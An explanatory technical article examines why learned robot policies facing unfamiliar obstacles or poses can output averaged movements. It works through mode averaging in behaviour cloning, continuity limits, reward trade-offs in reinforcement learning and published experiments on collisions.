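# Distribution shift in learned robot policies: why unfamiliar shapes and human poses can produce average movements

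## How a robot policy is trained and what counts as unfamiliar

A robot policy is a function that turns what a robot observes at one moment into its next action. In most current research it is a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the robot behaves well by some measure. Engineers train policies on recorded movements or in a simulated world, neither of which contains every shape, layout and person the robot will later come across. Researchers call the difference between the situations in training and those in use "distribution shift". They call an input "out of distribution" if it was absent from the training data or rare in it.

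A common explanation is that a policy faced with an unfamiliar obstacle or human posture produces an average of the movements it learned, and that this average can hit the obstacle or the person. This is plausible, but "average" can mean at least four things here, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

For example, a robot must drive past a post. The offset is the sideways distance from the centre of the post to the centre of the robot's path, negative on the left and positive on the right. Any path with an offset between −10 cm and +10 cm hits the post. Some training routes have an offset of −15 cm and the rest have an offset of +15 cm, so each clears the post by 5 cm.

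### What goes in and what comes out

In *PointWalker*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for the X30, a 55 kg four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints. Fifty times a second, the network receives an observation with three parts. The first comes from the robot's own body and contains 42 numbers for each of the last five time steps: joint positions and velocities, the body's rotation rate, the direction of gravity and the previous action. The second comes from four LiDARs, sensors that measure distance with laser light. Their readings form a point cloud, a set of positions where a beam struck something, which the software thins to 350 points. The third is an operator's speed command. The network outputs an action, which is a target angle for each of the twelve joints, and simple controllers turn these targets into motor torque.

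Other policies output only high-level commands, and a second network controls the legs. *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (Compton, Olkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that steers a humanoid robot by outputting only a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate, five times a second. Its input includes a LiDAR image with one pixel per degree, the position of the goal, and a depth image of just 26 by 30 pixels, which hold distances instead of colours. For the post, it is enough to treat the offset itself as the action.

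### Two ways to set the weights

Imitation learning starts from recordings. A person or a script steers the robot while software stores pairs of observation *o* and action *a*. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form, looks for the weights θ with which the policy π reproduces the recorded actions most closely. With a squared error, the quantity to minimise is

L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ‖aᵢ − π_θ(oᵢ)‖²

where N is the number of recorded pairs and the double bars measure the distance between the recorded action and the predicted one. This is the loss. The training program computes predictions for a batch of pairs, measures the error, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The formula averages errors, one per recorded pair. It contains no collisions and no success or failure, which is why Doshi, Bagatella and Coros (2024), in *Problem Space Transformations for Out-of-Distribution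 Generalisation in Behavioural Cloning*, call the loss a proxy for the real aim. At the post, suppose the recorded offset is 15 cm. A prediction of 21 cm and a prediction of 9 cm are both 6 cm off and add the same amount to the loss, but only the 9 cm path hits the post.

Reinforcement learning needs no recorded answers. The robot acts, usually in simulation, and a reward function gives it a number at every time step. The sum of these numbers over one attempt is the return, and training looks for the weights with the highest expected return:

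J(θ) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

The discount γ, which is 0.99 in PointWalker, makes later rewards count slightly less. E is the average over possible attempts, which differ in starting position, simulated world and the random variation in the policy's actions. The formula averages scores, not movements, and averaging scores does not by itself mean that the policy's movements will look average.

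In PointWalker, 8,192 simulated robots trained at once with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for about 50 hours on four graphics cards. The program draws each action at random from a bell curve centred on the network's output, so the robots try variations. A second network predicts the return from each situation. Each update makes actions that did better than predicted more probable and the others less probable, with a limit on how far the probabilities can shift. On the real robot, the software always uses the centre of the curve.

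What a policy learns depends heavily on the reward. Li and colleagues add up about twenty terms at every step. Holding the commanded speed earns up to 1.1 points, and each collision subtracts 0.2. An attempt ends early if the body stays in unwanted contact for about a second. Compton and colleagues subtract one point for every body part in contact. *Omni-Perception* (2025), which also concerns legged robots, rewards a velocity that combines the operator's command with a push away from nearby obstacles. All of these designs penalise contact or closeness without forbidding it, so a policy that hits the post in five simulated worlds out of a hundred may still have a higher expected return than one that never hits anything but rarely arrives.

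Simulation lets a robot fall thousands of times without damage, but no simulator matches reality exactly. Engineers therefore use domain randomisation, which means varying the simulated world during training so that the policy is trained on many versions of it. For PointWalker, the coefficient of friction ranged from 0.3 to 1.2, motor strength from 85 to 115 per cent, and the load from minus 10 kg to 50 kg, where a negative load imitates a lighter robot. The program also added about 2 cm of noise to the LiDAR points and invalidated 2 per cent of them. Separately, training made the terrain harder in stages, with gaps, for example, ranging from 15 cm to 1.1 m wide. These ranges broaden what is familiar to the policy only in the properties that engineers thought to vary, so training with more levels of friction does not add any new shapes of post.

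### Kinds of distribution shift

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort shifts by the part of the process that changed. They write the probability of one step of interaction as a product,

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

in which *s* is the state of the world, *s′* the next state and *r* the reward. The vertical bar means "given". A distribution shift is a difference in this joint probability between two situations, and it requires a change in the rule behind at least one factor. To show each change in isolation they built a gridworld, a board of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles and one goal, across which a simulated agent moves one cell at a time. The last column of the table carries their distinctions over to the post.

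| What changes | Gridworld before | Gridworld after | At the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent starts on the bottom side | Agent starts on the right side | The post is thicker or stands elsewhere |
| Dynamics | Obstacles stand still | Obstacles move one cell per step | A slippery floor carries the robot further sideways |
| Observation | Agent's local view has no offset | View shifts by one cell along both axes | The camera sits crooked |
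| Reward | −0.0001 per move, −10 for an obstacle, +10 for the goal | −0.1, −1 and +1 | A touch matters more than it did in training |
| Policy implementation | Network outputs keep full precision | Software rounds the outputs | The robot's chip calculates more coarsely |

Wibowo and colleagues count any layout fixed at the start of an attempt as part of the starting state, so an obstacle such as an unfamiliar post is a starting-state shift even if the robot starts where it always did. By the same logic, an unusual sitting posture is also a starting-state shift if the person has it from the outset, while an unusual way of moving is a shift in dynamics.

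Some robots learn the reward from people, which complicates the reward row. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who demonstrates keeping a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot may learn a reward for avoiding laptops when the person meant to keep liquids away from electronics. Such a reward can take an arbitrary value for an object that was not in the demonstrations.

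Gridworld experiments suggest that a policy that copes with one kind of shift will not reliably cope with another. Wibowo and colleagues changed one component of the task after 250 of 400 training episodes and let learning continue. With DQN, a method that learns a predicted return for each possible action, the success rate fell from 96 per cent to 80 when the obstacles began to move, and to 55 when the agent started from a new side. With PPO, moving obstacles did more harm than the new start, reducing the success rate from 73 per cent to 46, compared with 59 for the new start. These are averages of five runs with wide variation on a toy problem, and the agents could keep learning, unlike a robot with fixed weights. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a robot that copes with slippery floors can also handle a strange obstacle.

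Doshi and colleagues define the unfamiliar more broadly, as any state that is rare in the training data, however the robot got there. For example, a cloned policy's small errors may carry the robot a few centimetres off every recorded route. Doshi and colleagues would call that state unfamiliar, but Wibowo and colleagues would see no shift, because the environment has not changed.

### New shape, new position, new combination

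Some changes make a scene unfamiliar without changing the action the robot should take. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) separates changes that affect only appearance from changes that require different behaviour, such as a new object size or shape. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) makes finer distinctions for robot arms, with separate tests for a moved object, a changed shape, a swap of objects and a wholly different object. Even a changed shape may not require a different action if the robot can still grip the object in the same way.

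Painting the post red changes the camera image but leaves both routes safe. If the post is instead thicker, so that a route offset by less than 18 cm collides, both training routes hit it, so the robot would collide even without averaging them. If the post keeps its original thickness but stands 12 cm further to the right, the old right-hand route passes only 3 cm from its centre and hits it, while the left-hand route clears it easily.

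Unfamiliar combinations of familiar features are harder to spot. The training data may include thick posts in the open and thin posts beside a wall, but no thick post beside a wall, where the robot can pass on only one side. Human poses easily produce such combinations. If the data includes seated people only with lowered arms and standing people with raised arms, a seated person with a raised arm is a new combination.

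How unfamiliar a scene is to a policy also depends on the coordinates used to describe it. Doshi and colleagues trained policies to push a T-shaped block to a target, using 200 human demonstrations in which the block started inside a ring around the target. With positions measured from a fixed point, the policies generally failed once the block started a little way outside the ring. The researchers then measured positions from the robot's pusher and treated every object beyond a set distance as if it were at that distance. This made many starts far outside the ring look like starts inside it, and the policies often succeeded from them. The gain was much smaller on a real arm. Over fifteen trials with unfamiliar starts, the block covered an average of 21 per cent of the way to the target, compared with 16 per cent with fixed coordinates.

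A robot's sensors, or the software that processes their readings, can completely hide what is unfamiliar about a scene. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a robot whose laser scanner measures 1,080 distances in all directions. Software reduces these to eleven forward-facing distances before the safety module uses them. At a range of two metres, each of the eleven covers more than half a metre of the scene, so objects with quite different outlines can produce the same numbers. *RangeNav* (2026) notes that a forward-facing depth camera misses obstacles to the side that an all-round LiDAR detects. LiDAR can miss obstacles too. Compton and colleagues covered a glass door with cardboard because their robot might otherwise have tried to walk through it, and they found that thin tubes hung at head height return very little signal.

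In an extreme case from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and its camera mirrors the image. The agent receives the image "left" 70 per cent of the time in both situations, so checking the images alone could not reveal the change, though the agent's first movements might.

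Conversely, a scene can require familiar movements but produce unfamiliar sensor readings. Li and colleagues trained one version of their policy only on solid stairs, then tested it on stairs made of steel grating. The treads would have supported the robot, but the laser beams passed through the gaps, and the robot stalled at the bottom with at most one front foot on the first step. Unfamiliar input does not always cause failure, however. With the full version of the policy, which was also trained on simulated gratings, the robot walked over gravel and sand that no training terrain resembled.

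### Four candidates for "the average"

When a robot runs into an unfamiliar obstacle or person, then, which average, if any, explains the collision? There are four candidates:

- An average between correct routes: for the same view of the post the recordings contain both −15 cm and +15 cm, and the policy outputs their conditional mean, 0 cm, which hits the post.
- An average over training worlds: reinforcement learning selects the behaviour with the best return across all simulated worlds, and that behaviour fails in the particular world at hand.
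- An average over the whole training set: the input is so strange that the network extracts nothing useful from it, and the output drifts towards the optimal constant solution, the single action that would have given the lowest training loss if the policy had ignored its input.
- An average over human bodies: the software that estimates a person's posture pulls an unusual posture towards a typical one, and the robot moves through a space that it wrongly takes to be empty.

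## Averages between two correct routes

A network can output an average of two correct routes for two reasons. The recordings may conflict, meaning they contain different actions for what the network receives as the same input. Or they may agree everywhere, but the correct action flips from left to right between two nearly identical inputs, and the network's output passes through the values in between. The robot can hit the post in either case, but extra recordings can shrink the problem only in the second.

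### Conflicting recordings

Suppose the robot stands directly in front of the post. In some recordings from this position the operator went left and in others right, and nothing in the observation reveals which side the operator had in mind. The policy has to output a single offset *c* for this observation. Its expected squared error is

E[(a − c)² | o] = (c − E[a | o])² + Var(a | o)

where E[a | o] is the average recorded action for the observation *o*, and Var(a | o) is the average squared distance of the recorded actions from that average. To derive this, write a − c as the sum of (a − E[a | o]) and (E[a | o] − c), then square it. The cross term averages to zero because deviations above and below a mean cancel out. Training cannot change the variance, so the best it can do is to make the other term zero by setting *c* equal to E[a | o], the conditional mean.

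If half of the recordings have an offset of −15 cm and half +15 cm, the conditional mean is 0 cm and the robot drives into the post. Every recording is then 15 cm away from the prediction, so the average squared error is 225. A policy that always output +15 cm would match half of the recordings exactly and miss the other half by 30 cm. Its average squared error would be 450, so the loss is twice as high for a correct route as for the collision. Ten times as many recordings with the same split would give the same result. Roboticists call each of the good alternatives a mode, and this mistake mode averaging.

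The average can still clear the post if most recordings pass it on the same side. If a share *p* of the recordings goes right, the conditional mean is 15·(2p − 1) cm. If one recording in ten goes left, the policy outputs +12 cm and clears the post by 2 cm, but if one in five goes left, it outputs +9 cm and collides. At this post, averaging causes a collision once the less common side makes up more than a sixth of the recordings.

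The policy's output also depends on the choice of loss. The average absolute error |a − c| is lowest at the median of the recorded actions instead of the mean. If 60 per cent of the recordings go right, the median is +15 cm, a safe route, while the mean is +3 cm. But with an exactly even split, every output between −15 and +15 cm has the same average absolute error of 15 cm, so minimising the loss does not move the output away from the post.

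All of this assumes that the network cannot distinguish the left-hand recordings from the right-hand ones, which is often true only at the start of a movement. Once the robot has drifted slightly left, its view resembles those from which most operators continued left, so the conditional mean is a left-hand action. A policy that chooses a new action several times a second may therefore begin with an average and still get round the post if the robot drifts early enough.

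### Neighbouring starts with opposite answers

Now suppose the recordings never conflict, because the operator always took the −15 cm route when the robot started left of the centre line and the +15 cm route when it started right. Standard neural networks compute continuous functions, so their output cannot jump when the input changes slightly. As the starting position moves across the centre line, the output goes from −15 to +15 cm and must take every value in between, including 0 cm.

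For example, if the output rises linearly from −15 to +15 cm as the starting position moves from 2 cm left of centre to 2 cm right of it, the output changes by 7.5 cm per centimetre. It lies between −10 and +10 cm whenever the start is within 10/7.5 = 1.33 cm of the centre, so every start in a band 2.67 cm wide leads to a collision. Recordings from starts close to the centre can make the rise steeper. If the same rise happened over 4 mm of starting position, the band would be 2.7 mm wide. The band cannot disappear entirely if the output is continuous and uses both sides.

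*Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this failure in simulation and on a real robot, with policies trained by reinforcement learning. In simulation, a vehicle had to pass an obstacle in the middle of its path. The continuous policies steered left when the vehicle started on the left and right when it started on the right, but drove straight ahead when it started near the centre. The starting positions that led to a collision spanned less than a centimetre, so tests from random positions hardly ever revealed the problem. In the real-world test, a wheeled warehouse robot drove towards a square obstacle at 0.3 metres per second. Under a continuous policy, it avoided the obstacle when it started to one side but hit it when it started in the centre.

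A continuous policy can still avoid the post by always passing on the left. This is safe from any start in front of the post, though the route is longer for a robot starting on the right. The averaging comes from training the policy to take the shorter side each time, or to copy operators who used both sides. Zou and colleagues prove that a continuous policy cannot match the best behaviour when the best routes pass on both sides. They also prove a stronger result for starts that surround the obstacle, where always passing on the same side does not work either.

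The stronger proof can be pictured with robots placed all around the post and an imaginary elastic loop connecting each one to its neighbours. Under a continuous policy, the loop may stretch as the robots move, but it cannot break. The goal is a region beside the post that can shrink to a point without crossing the post. A loop around the post cannot end up inside that region unless part of it passes through the post, so at least one robot must collide or fail to reach the goal in the time allowed.

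Control theorists knew a related result long before neural networks became common in robotics. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas, 2021) explains that no single continuous, time-invariant controller can steer a robot to its goal from every obstacle-free start. "Time-invariant" means that the command depends only on where the robot is now. The result also assumes that the goal is stable, so that a robot pushed slightly away from it returns. Under these conditions, there is always at least one point besides the goal where the robot comes to a standstill. The robot may stop in front of the obstacle, so the result does not by itself predict a collision.

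The result also doesn't mean that failures are frequent. The starting points that cause failure may form such a thin set that a randomly placed robot has no chance of starting exactly on one. But Berkane and colleagues also point out that, under continuous control, arbitrarily small disturbances can be enough to trap a robot away from its goal.

### Memory, randomness and switching

The impossibility result does not apply to controllers that use memory, randomness or abrupt switching. Berkane and colleagues designed a controller with three modes. One steers the robot towards the goal, and the other two steer it around the obstacle towards one of two auxiliary points. The controller stores its current mode and changes it only after the robot has crossed a margin, a rule called hysteresis. They proved that if the obstacles are non-overlapping ellipsoids, a robot treated as a single point reaches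 its goal from every starting point outside the obstacles without hitting any of them.

A policy that can switch between two routes can still average them if it doesn't remember which one it chose. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) simulated a vehicle that moved forward at constant speed and chose among five steering commands, so its policy could jump from left to right without passing through the values between. It steered left when its measured position was left of centre and right when it was right of centre. With measurement noise of magnitude 0.1, the vehicle cleared the obstacle when it started 0.15 to either side but crashed when it started at the centre, because the noise kept changing which side it appeared to be on. Each command the network output pointed round the obstacle, but the alternating commands cancelled out over time and the vehicle drove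 straight ahead.

One remedy is to train two policies for two overlapping regions and to keep using one until the robot leaves its region. Noise smaller than the overlap then cannot make the robot switch sides. *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (2026) tested a hand-written method without such a rule. At every step, the method chose again which side of an obstacle to pass, always taking the option closest to the goal. It switched options 55 times, compared with 10 for a learned policy, and needed 143 steps instead of 98, although the paths were about the same length. In one case, turning back and forth brought the robot into an obstacle.

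Random choice has the same weakness. A robot in front of the post could choose the left or right route at random, which would resolve a conflict in the recordings. But if it chose again every tenth of a second, the left and right commands would largely cancel. Policies that choose at random therefore need a way to keep to one choice. Many output a chunk, a series of actions for the next few steps, and use a new observation only after the robot has carried out part or all of it.

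### Two earlier experiments

*Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Control Learning by Mixture of Experts* (Tang and Hauser, 2018) tested the effect of neighbouring inputs with opposite answers. An optimisation program calculated routes for a simulated quadcopter flying past a sphere, across about 617,000 problems that varied the starting position and the sphere's position and radius. The program stored only the best route it found for each problem, so no input had two conflicting answers. As the starting position moved vertically, the best route switched from passing above the sphere to passing below it.

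A single network learned to predict the whole route from the seven numbers that described a problem. The alternative was a mixture of experts, in which a classifier selects one of eight smaller networks to predict the route. A controller then made the simulated quadcopter follow each prediction. Each flight's score was its smallest distance from the sphere's surface, which was negative if the flight entered the sphere. With spheres of radius 1 to 5, the average score was −0.315 for the single network and −0.167 for a mixture that grouped its training routes with a general clustering method. It was −0.043 for a mixture in which each smaller network learned from routes that the sphere pushed in a similar direction. Without an obstacle, both types of network succeeded in all 1,000 test flights.

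Even the best mixture grazed the sphere, and Tang and Hauser recommend a safety margin. They also tested a task in which a motor swings a pendulum upright. The single network succeeded in 717 of 1,000 attempts and the mixture in 998. Training all parts of the mixture further, together, reduced its prediction error from 0.030 to between 0.026 and 0.028, but also reduced its successes to between 896 and 969. Near a flip, a prediction halfway between two answers lowers the average error but ruins the movement, so a policy with lower error on test data isn't necessarily better.

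Wang, Dasari and colleagues (2023) tested conflicting recordings in *Manipulate by Seeing*. A robot arm had to push an object to a target without disturbing an obstacle in the middle. People recorded 100 demonstrations, half passing on the left and half on the right, and each method then had 20 trials on the real arm. Behaviour cloning with a squared error failed every trial, pushing the object forward into the obstacle, as expected from a policy that learns the conditional mean. The same method had succeeded in 70 per cent of trials without the obstacle, also with 100 demonstrations, so it was able to learn to push.

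The conflicting recordings barely affected two other methods in the comparison. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings with added rewards, succeeded in 90 per cent of the trials, and the researchers' own method succeeded in 95 per cent. Their method takes candidate actions from the training data, predicts the view after each one, and carries out the action whose predicted view is closest to the goal by a learned measure of distance. Because it selects one candidate instead of blending them, it does not average the two routes into a push straight ahead. The test clearly shows the effect that conflicting recordings can have, but its even split and central obstacle are close to the worst case for a squared error.

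### Outputs that can represent both routes

Current remedies change what the network outputs. A mixture-density output describes several bell curves, each with a centre, a width and a weight. At the post, one curve can be centred at −15 cm and another at +15 cm. The software picks a curve at random or takes the one with the largest weight. Zou and colleagues used the largest weight so that the action could jump as the start moved across the centre line. Their warehouse robot then avoided the obstacle from the central start as well. This rule does not consider earlier choices, so in principle it is still vulnerable to the noise problem that de Priester and colleagues described.

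A quantile output gives a series of values in increasing order. A tenth of the recorded actions fall below the value at level 0.1, and half fall below the value at level 0.5, which is the median. Software can use the median every time or pick a level at random and use its value. At the post, levels well below 0.5 should give −15 cm and levels well above it +15 cm. A continuous network may still produce values in between for levels close to 0.5.

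Diffusion policies and the related flow-matching policies begin with random noise and turn it into an action step by step. Flow matching also uses a squared error, so each step is still an average, but of a different set of recordings. During training, the program mixes a recorded action with noise, and the network learns the average direction from such a mixture towards the recorded actions that could have produced it. If the half-finished action already leans to the right, most of the matching recordings went right, and the average direction leads to +15 cm. A different starting noise leads to −15 cm. If training has gone well, only a narrow range of starting noise should end up between the two. Diffusion policies may also repeat a training movement where it no longer suits the scene.

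In *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared four such outputs in a simulated scene much like the post. A robot arm had to pick up a tin of soup and put it in a basket, with a 6 × 4.4 × 19 cm box in the direct path. There were only two demonstrations, one round each side of the box with a sideways offset of about 15 cm, and both began with identical camera images and joint positions. All four policies started from the same pretrained vision-language-action model, which turns images and a written instruction into robot actions, and received the same amount of further training. Each policy then made 100 attempts from the starting position in the demonstrations.

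The researchers also recorded two demonstrations without the box, again with detours to opposite sides, and trained a separate set of policies on them.

| Output | Success without the box | Success with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with squared error | 100% | 0% |
| Regression with absolute error | 100% | 0% |
| Quantiles, always the median | 100% | 0% |
| Quantiles, random level | 92% | 6% |
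| Flow matching | 3% | 0% |

The two regression policies gave a first command between the demonstrated ones, close to straight ahead. This worked in the open but failed every time with the box in the way. A script written to take the direct approach also failed, touching the box in 179 of 475 steps, which confirms that the box blocked the direct route. Because these outputs contain no randomness, their 100 attempts are in effect one attempt repeated. Besides the box, the scenes also differed in detour width and approach height.

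Flow matching failed in 97 per cent of attempts even without the box, so its failure with the box is not evidence of averaging. Its first commands were spread over a wide range rather than clustered at the two demonstrated values or at their mean. Two demonstrations may have been too few for it.

Random quantile levels produced some successes. In the run that Wang, Wu and colleagues illustrate, three of them passed on the left and three on the right. Other sampling rules raised the success rate to between 13 and 15 per cent, which is still far too low for a usable robot. An output that can represent both routes removes the mathematical reason for driving into the box, but the robot must still learn the rest of the task from few examples.

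Averages were much rarer when Fujita, Ichiwara and colleagues (2026) tested a real robot in *Energy-Score Stabilized Attentive Mixture-Density Policy*. An arm with eight joints had to reach round an obstacle and grasp a plastic bottle. The training data contained 48 demonstrations, with eight round each side of the obstacle for each of three bottle positions. Every model then had 200 trials over five bottle positions, two of which were not in the training data. The researchers counted a failure as mode averaging if the arm hit the front of the obstacle or took an unsuitable path away from the target's direction.

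By this measure, a deterministic network averaged in 7 per cent of trials, or 14 of 200. The proposed mixture-density models did so in 0 to 2.5 per cent. A network that output only one bell curve also averaged in 2.5 per cent, or 5 trials. Conflicting recordings alone do not easily explain that result, because a single curve fitted to equal numbers of left and right routes has its centre between them and should fail about as often as the deterministic network. The gap between 14 and 5 failures is also small enough that chance may have contributed.

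The networks' memory may explain why even the deterministic model usually avoided the obstacle. Fujita and colleagues examined the networks' internal states during successful grasps. In the mixture model, the states for left-hand and right-hand movements separated almost immediately. In the deterministic model, they overlapped until about the seventeenth step, or 1.7 seconds into the movement, and then separated. This fits the idea that a policy can start with an average movement and recover once it has drifted to one side. The behaviour cloning policy in the 2023 pushing test had no record of how the movement had begun, because it received only the current camera image and an image of the goal.

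Most of the difference in success rates in the bottle test had other causes. The proposed mixtures grasped the bottle in about 70 per cent of trials and a diffusion policy in about 45 per cent, but the diffusion policy's main problem was that it did not start moving in 20 per cent of trials. In a second task, with a moving object, the mixtures sometimes made the arm vibrate because they combined their bell curves by weight when calculating a command, and the weights changed too quickly. Slowing these changes reduced the vibration but also lowered the success rate.

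### How often does the conflict occur?

Everyday robot tasks may contain fewer conflicts than these experiments suggest. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, Wang, Wu and colleagues found that squared-error regression succeeded in 96.0 per cent of attempts and flow matching in 96.3 per cent. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) reports results consistent with common simulated benchmarks having few conflicting actions in their recordings. It also found that some models built to represent several routes lost that ability or broke down late in training, so choosing such a model does not guarantee that it can still represent both routes after training.

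*Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) tested averaging directly. For each observation, trained flow policies generated 16 chunks of actions from different noise, and the robot carried out their mean instead of a single chunk. In three evaluations, the average success rate did not fall, although some individual tasks improved and others got worse. If the 16 chunks are slight variations on one good movement, their mean is another good movement. These were single runs, and benchmark averages could hide a few tasks in which the mean lies between two routes.

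*Much Ado About Noising* (2025) compares policies on common behaviour cloning benchmarks. It attributes the advantage of diffusion and flow policies to computing an action in several supervised steps with some added noise, rather than to the usual explanation that they can represent several alternatives. A simple regression policy with two steps performed about as well as the flow policies. So when a diffusion policy beats a regression policy on such a benchmark, the result does not show that the regression policy was averaging.

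This evidence suggests a limit on how common mode averaging is, but it does not contradict the derivation. A policy can average harmlessly for most of a task and fail at the one point where it has to choose between routes. *MARS Policy* (2026) builds on this observation by keeping several alternatives only at ambiguous decision points and using a deterministic output for the rest of the movement.

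### What unfamiliar geometry adds

These examples are not distribution shift as Wibowo and colleagues define it, because nothing in the environment had changed. The simulated arm hit a fixed box from a start that was in its training data, and the quadcopter's test problems came from the same ranges as its training problems. A collision caused by an average is therefore not by itself evidence that the robot met something unfamiliar.

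Unfamiliar geometry can still make a harmless average dangerous. Suppose that operators passed through an open space with offsets of −15 and +15 cm for no particular reason, and the policy learned to drive down the middle. If someone then puts a post in the middle and the policy, which has never seen one, does not change its output, the robot will hit the post, although both recorded routes would have been safe. The two soup scenes suggest how this could happen, but Wang, Wu and colleagues did not test it directly because they trained new policies for the scene with the box.

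A thicker post can have the same effect. When one recording in ten goes left, the policy outputs +12 cm and clears the familiar post. If the new post blocks any path within 13 cm of its centre, the recorded routes at 15 cm still clear it, but the policy's route at 12 cm hits it.

Gaps in the training data can also widen the band of starts that lead to a collision. If all recorded starts were at least 10 cm from the centre line, the data would not determine how the output should change across the 20 cm gap between the two sides. If the output rose linearly from −15 to +15 cm across that gap, every start within 6.67 cm of the centre line would lead to a collision, five times the distance in the earlier example. A gap between familiar obstacle shapes or positions can have the same effect if the correct side differs at its two ends. The network's output need not change linearly across the gap,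 but if it is continuous, it must pass through the values that cause a collision.

When an observation lies beyond the training data, with no familiar examples on either side, neither the loss nor continuity predicts an average action. An observation absent from the recordings has no recorded actions from which to compute a conditional mean, and the loss contains no term for it. Continuity only rules out sudden jumps in the output. The rest depends on the network and its training, and the output may stay near one recorded route or leave the range of recorded actions.

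The bottle test could have helped to separate these possibilities because two of its five positions were new to the policies. But Fujita and colleagues report the rate of mode averaging only for all five positions together, so it is unclear whether the arm averaged more often at the new ones.

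## What reinforcement learning averages over

Reinforcement learning has no recorded actions to average into a conditional mean. Instead, it roughly maximises expected return, which is the average return over possible outcomes. This would imply average movements only if the action with the best average return were close to the average of the best actions, which is often not the case where collisions are possible.

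### A post of unknown width

Suppose posts come in two widths and the robot always passes on the right. It needs an offset of at least 10 cm to clear a narrow post and at least 20 cm to clear a wide one. Its sensors detect the post but not its width, and half of the posts in training are wide. The robot loses one point for every centimetre of offset, and a collision deducts a further 100 points in one version of the task and 8 in another.

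| Offset | Narrow post | Wide post | Average cost, penalty 100 | Average cost, penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | hit | hit | 100 | 8 |
| 10 cm | cleared | hit | 60 | 14 |
| 15 cm | cleared | hit | 65 | 19 |
| 20 cm | cleared | cleared | 20 | 20 |

If the robot knew the post's width, it would choose an offset of 10 cm or 20 cm. The mean of these, 15 cm, is not the best choice under any penalty, because it hits the same posts as 10 cm and makes the detour longer. With a penalty of 100, the best offset is 20 cm, which clears every post. With a penalty of 8, it is 0 cm, so the robot drives into the post.

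The best policy depends on the mix of training worlds as much as on the collision penalty. If only one post in twenty is wide and a collision carries a penalty of 100 points, a policy loses 15 points on average with a 10 cm offset and still loses 20 with a 20 cm offset. The best policy therefore uses the 10 cm offset, even though it hits every wide post.

Reinforcement learning looks for the action *a* that maximises E[R(a, w)], where R is the return and *w* the simulated world. The argument about average behaviour replaces this action with E[a*(w)], the mean of the actions that are best in each world. The two are equal if the return falls with the squared distance from the best action, by the same derivation as for the conditional mean. For example, the ideal speed might be 0.4 metres per second with a heavy load and 0.8 with a light one, with both loads equally common. If the reward subtracts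 the squared difference from the ideal speed, a policy that cannot sense the load does best at 0.6 metres per second. A collision penalty does not follow this squared form, because it jumps from zero to its full amount at the edge of the post.

This applies only where the policy cannot distinguish the worlds. With a width sensor, it could use 10 cm for narrow posts and 20 cm for wide ones, reducing the average penalty to 15 points without any collisions.

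Now suppose the robot meets a post that needs 30 cm. The policy without a width sensor hits it every time, whether it learned 0, 10 or 20 cm in training. A policy that had averaged its actions to 15 cm would hit it too, so we can't tell from the collision whether the policy averaged its actions.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning can still average over actions. This can come from the bell curve that many policies sample actions from during training, from a teacher policy that has more information than its student, or from properties of the simulated world that the sensors don't measure.

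### The centre of the bell curve

After training, many robots, including PointWalker, use only the centre of the bell curve. In principle, a policy can therefore succeed in training because of random variation that is absent when the robot is used.

The original post blocks offsets between −10 and +10 cm and has free space on both sides. The robot loses one point for each centimetre of detour and 100 for a collision. If the curve has a standard deviation of 2 cm, the best centre is about 15 cm to one side, and fewer than 1 per cent of attempts end in a collision. If the designer fixes the standard deviation at 40 cm, the best centre is 0 cm, which is on the post. Random variation still makes the robot miss the post in about 80 per cent of training attempts, and moving the centre sideways would lose more points to longer detours than it would save by reducing collisions. The real robot always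 uses the centre, so it hits the post on every attempt.

This requires a curve much wider than the post. The wide curve loses about 52 points per attempt and the narrow one about 16, so training that can adjust the width should normally narrow it. A large bonus for random behaviour, which some methods include to encourage exploration, could counteract this. The real and simulated collisions that Zou and colleagues found arose instead because neighbouring starting points had opposite answers.

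In *Direct Random Search for Fine Tuning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gillen, Ozmen and Byl (2021) tested whether training a policy without this randomness in its actions makes it more reliable. They took trained policies for simulated robots and always used the most likely action, which is the centre of the distribution when the action probabilities form a bell curve. Their program created variants of each policy by adding small random changes to its weights, ran each variant once, and shifted the weights towards the variants with higher returns.

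A simulated two-legged walker was tested from 300 starting conditions before and after this tuning. An attempt counted as a failure if a part other than a foot touched the ground or a fall was imminent. The failure rate dropped from 43 per cent to 4 per cent for a policy trained with the DDPG method, and from 19 per cent to 12 per cent for one trained with A2C. The PPO policy had no failures before tuning and one afterwards.

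These results show that a policy can fail often from familiar starts even when its average return looks decent. They are not evidence of averaging between two good actions. DDPG improved the most, but it adds noise to a single output instead of learning a bell curve, and the extra training may have helped for reasons unrelated to randomness.

### Students that see less than their teachers

In teacher-student training, engineers first train a teacher policy with full information from the simulator, such as the exact width of every post. They then train a student policy, which receives only the robot's sensor readings, to copy the teacher. Even if the teacher learned entirely by reinforcement learning, the student learns by imitation, so it again learns a conditional mean, which is the average of the teacher's actions across the situations that could produce the same sensor readings.

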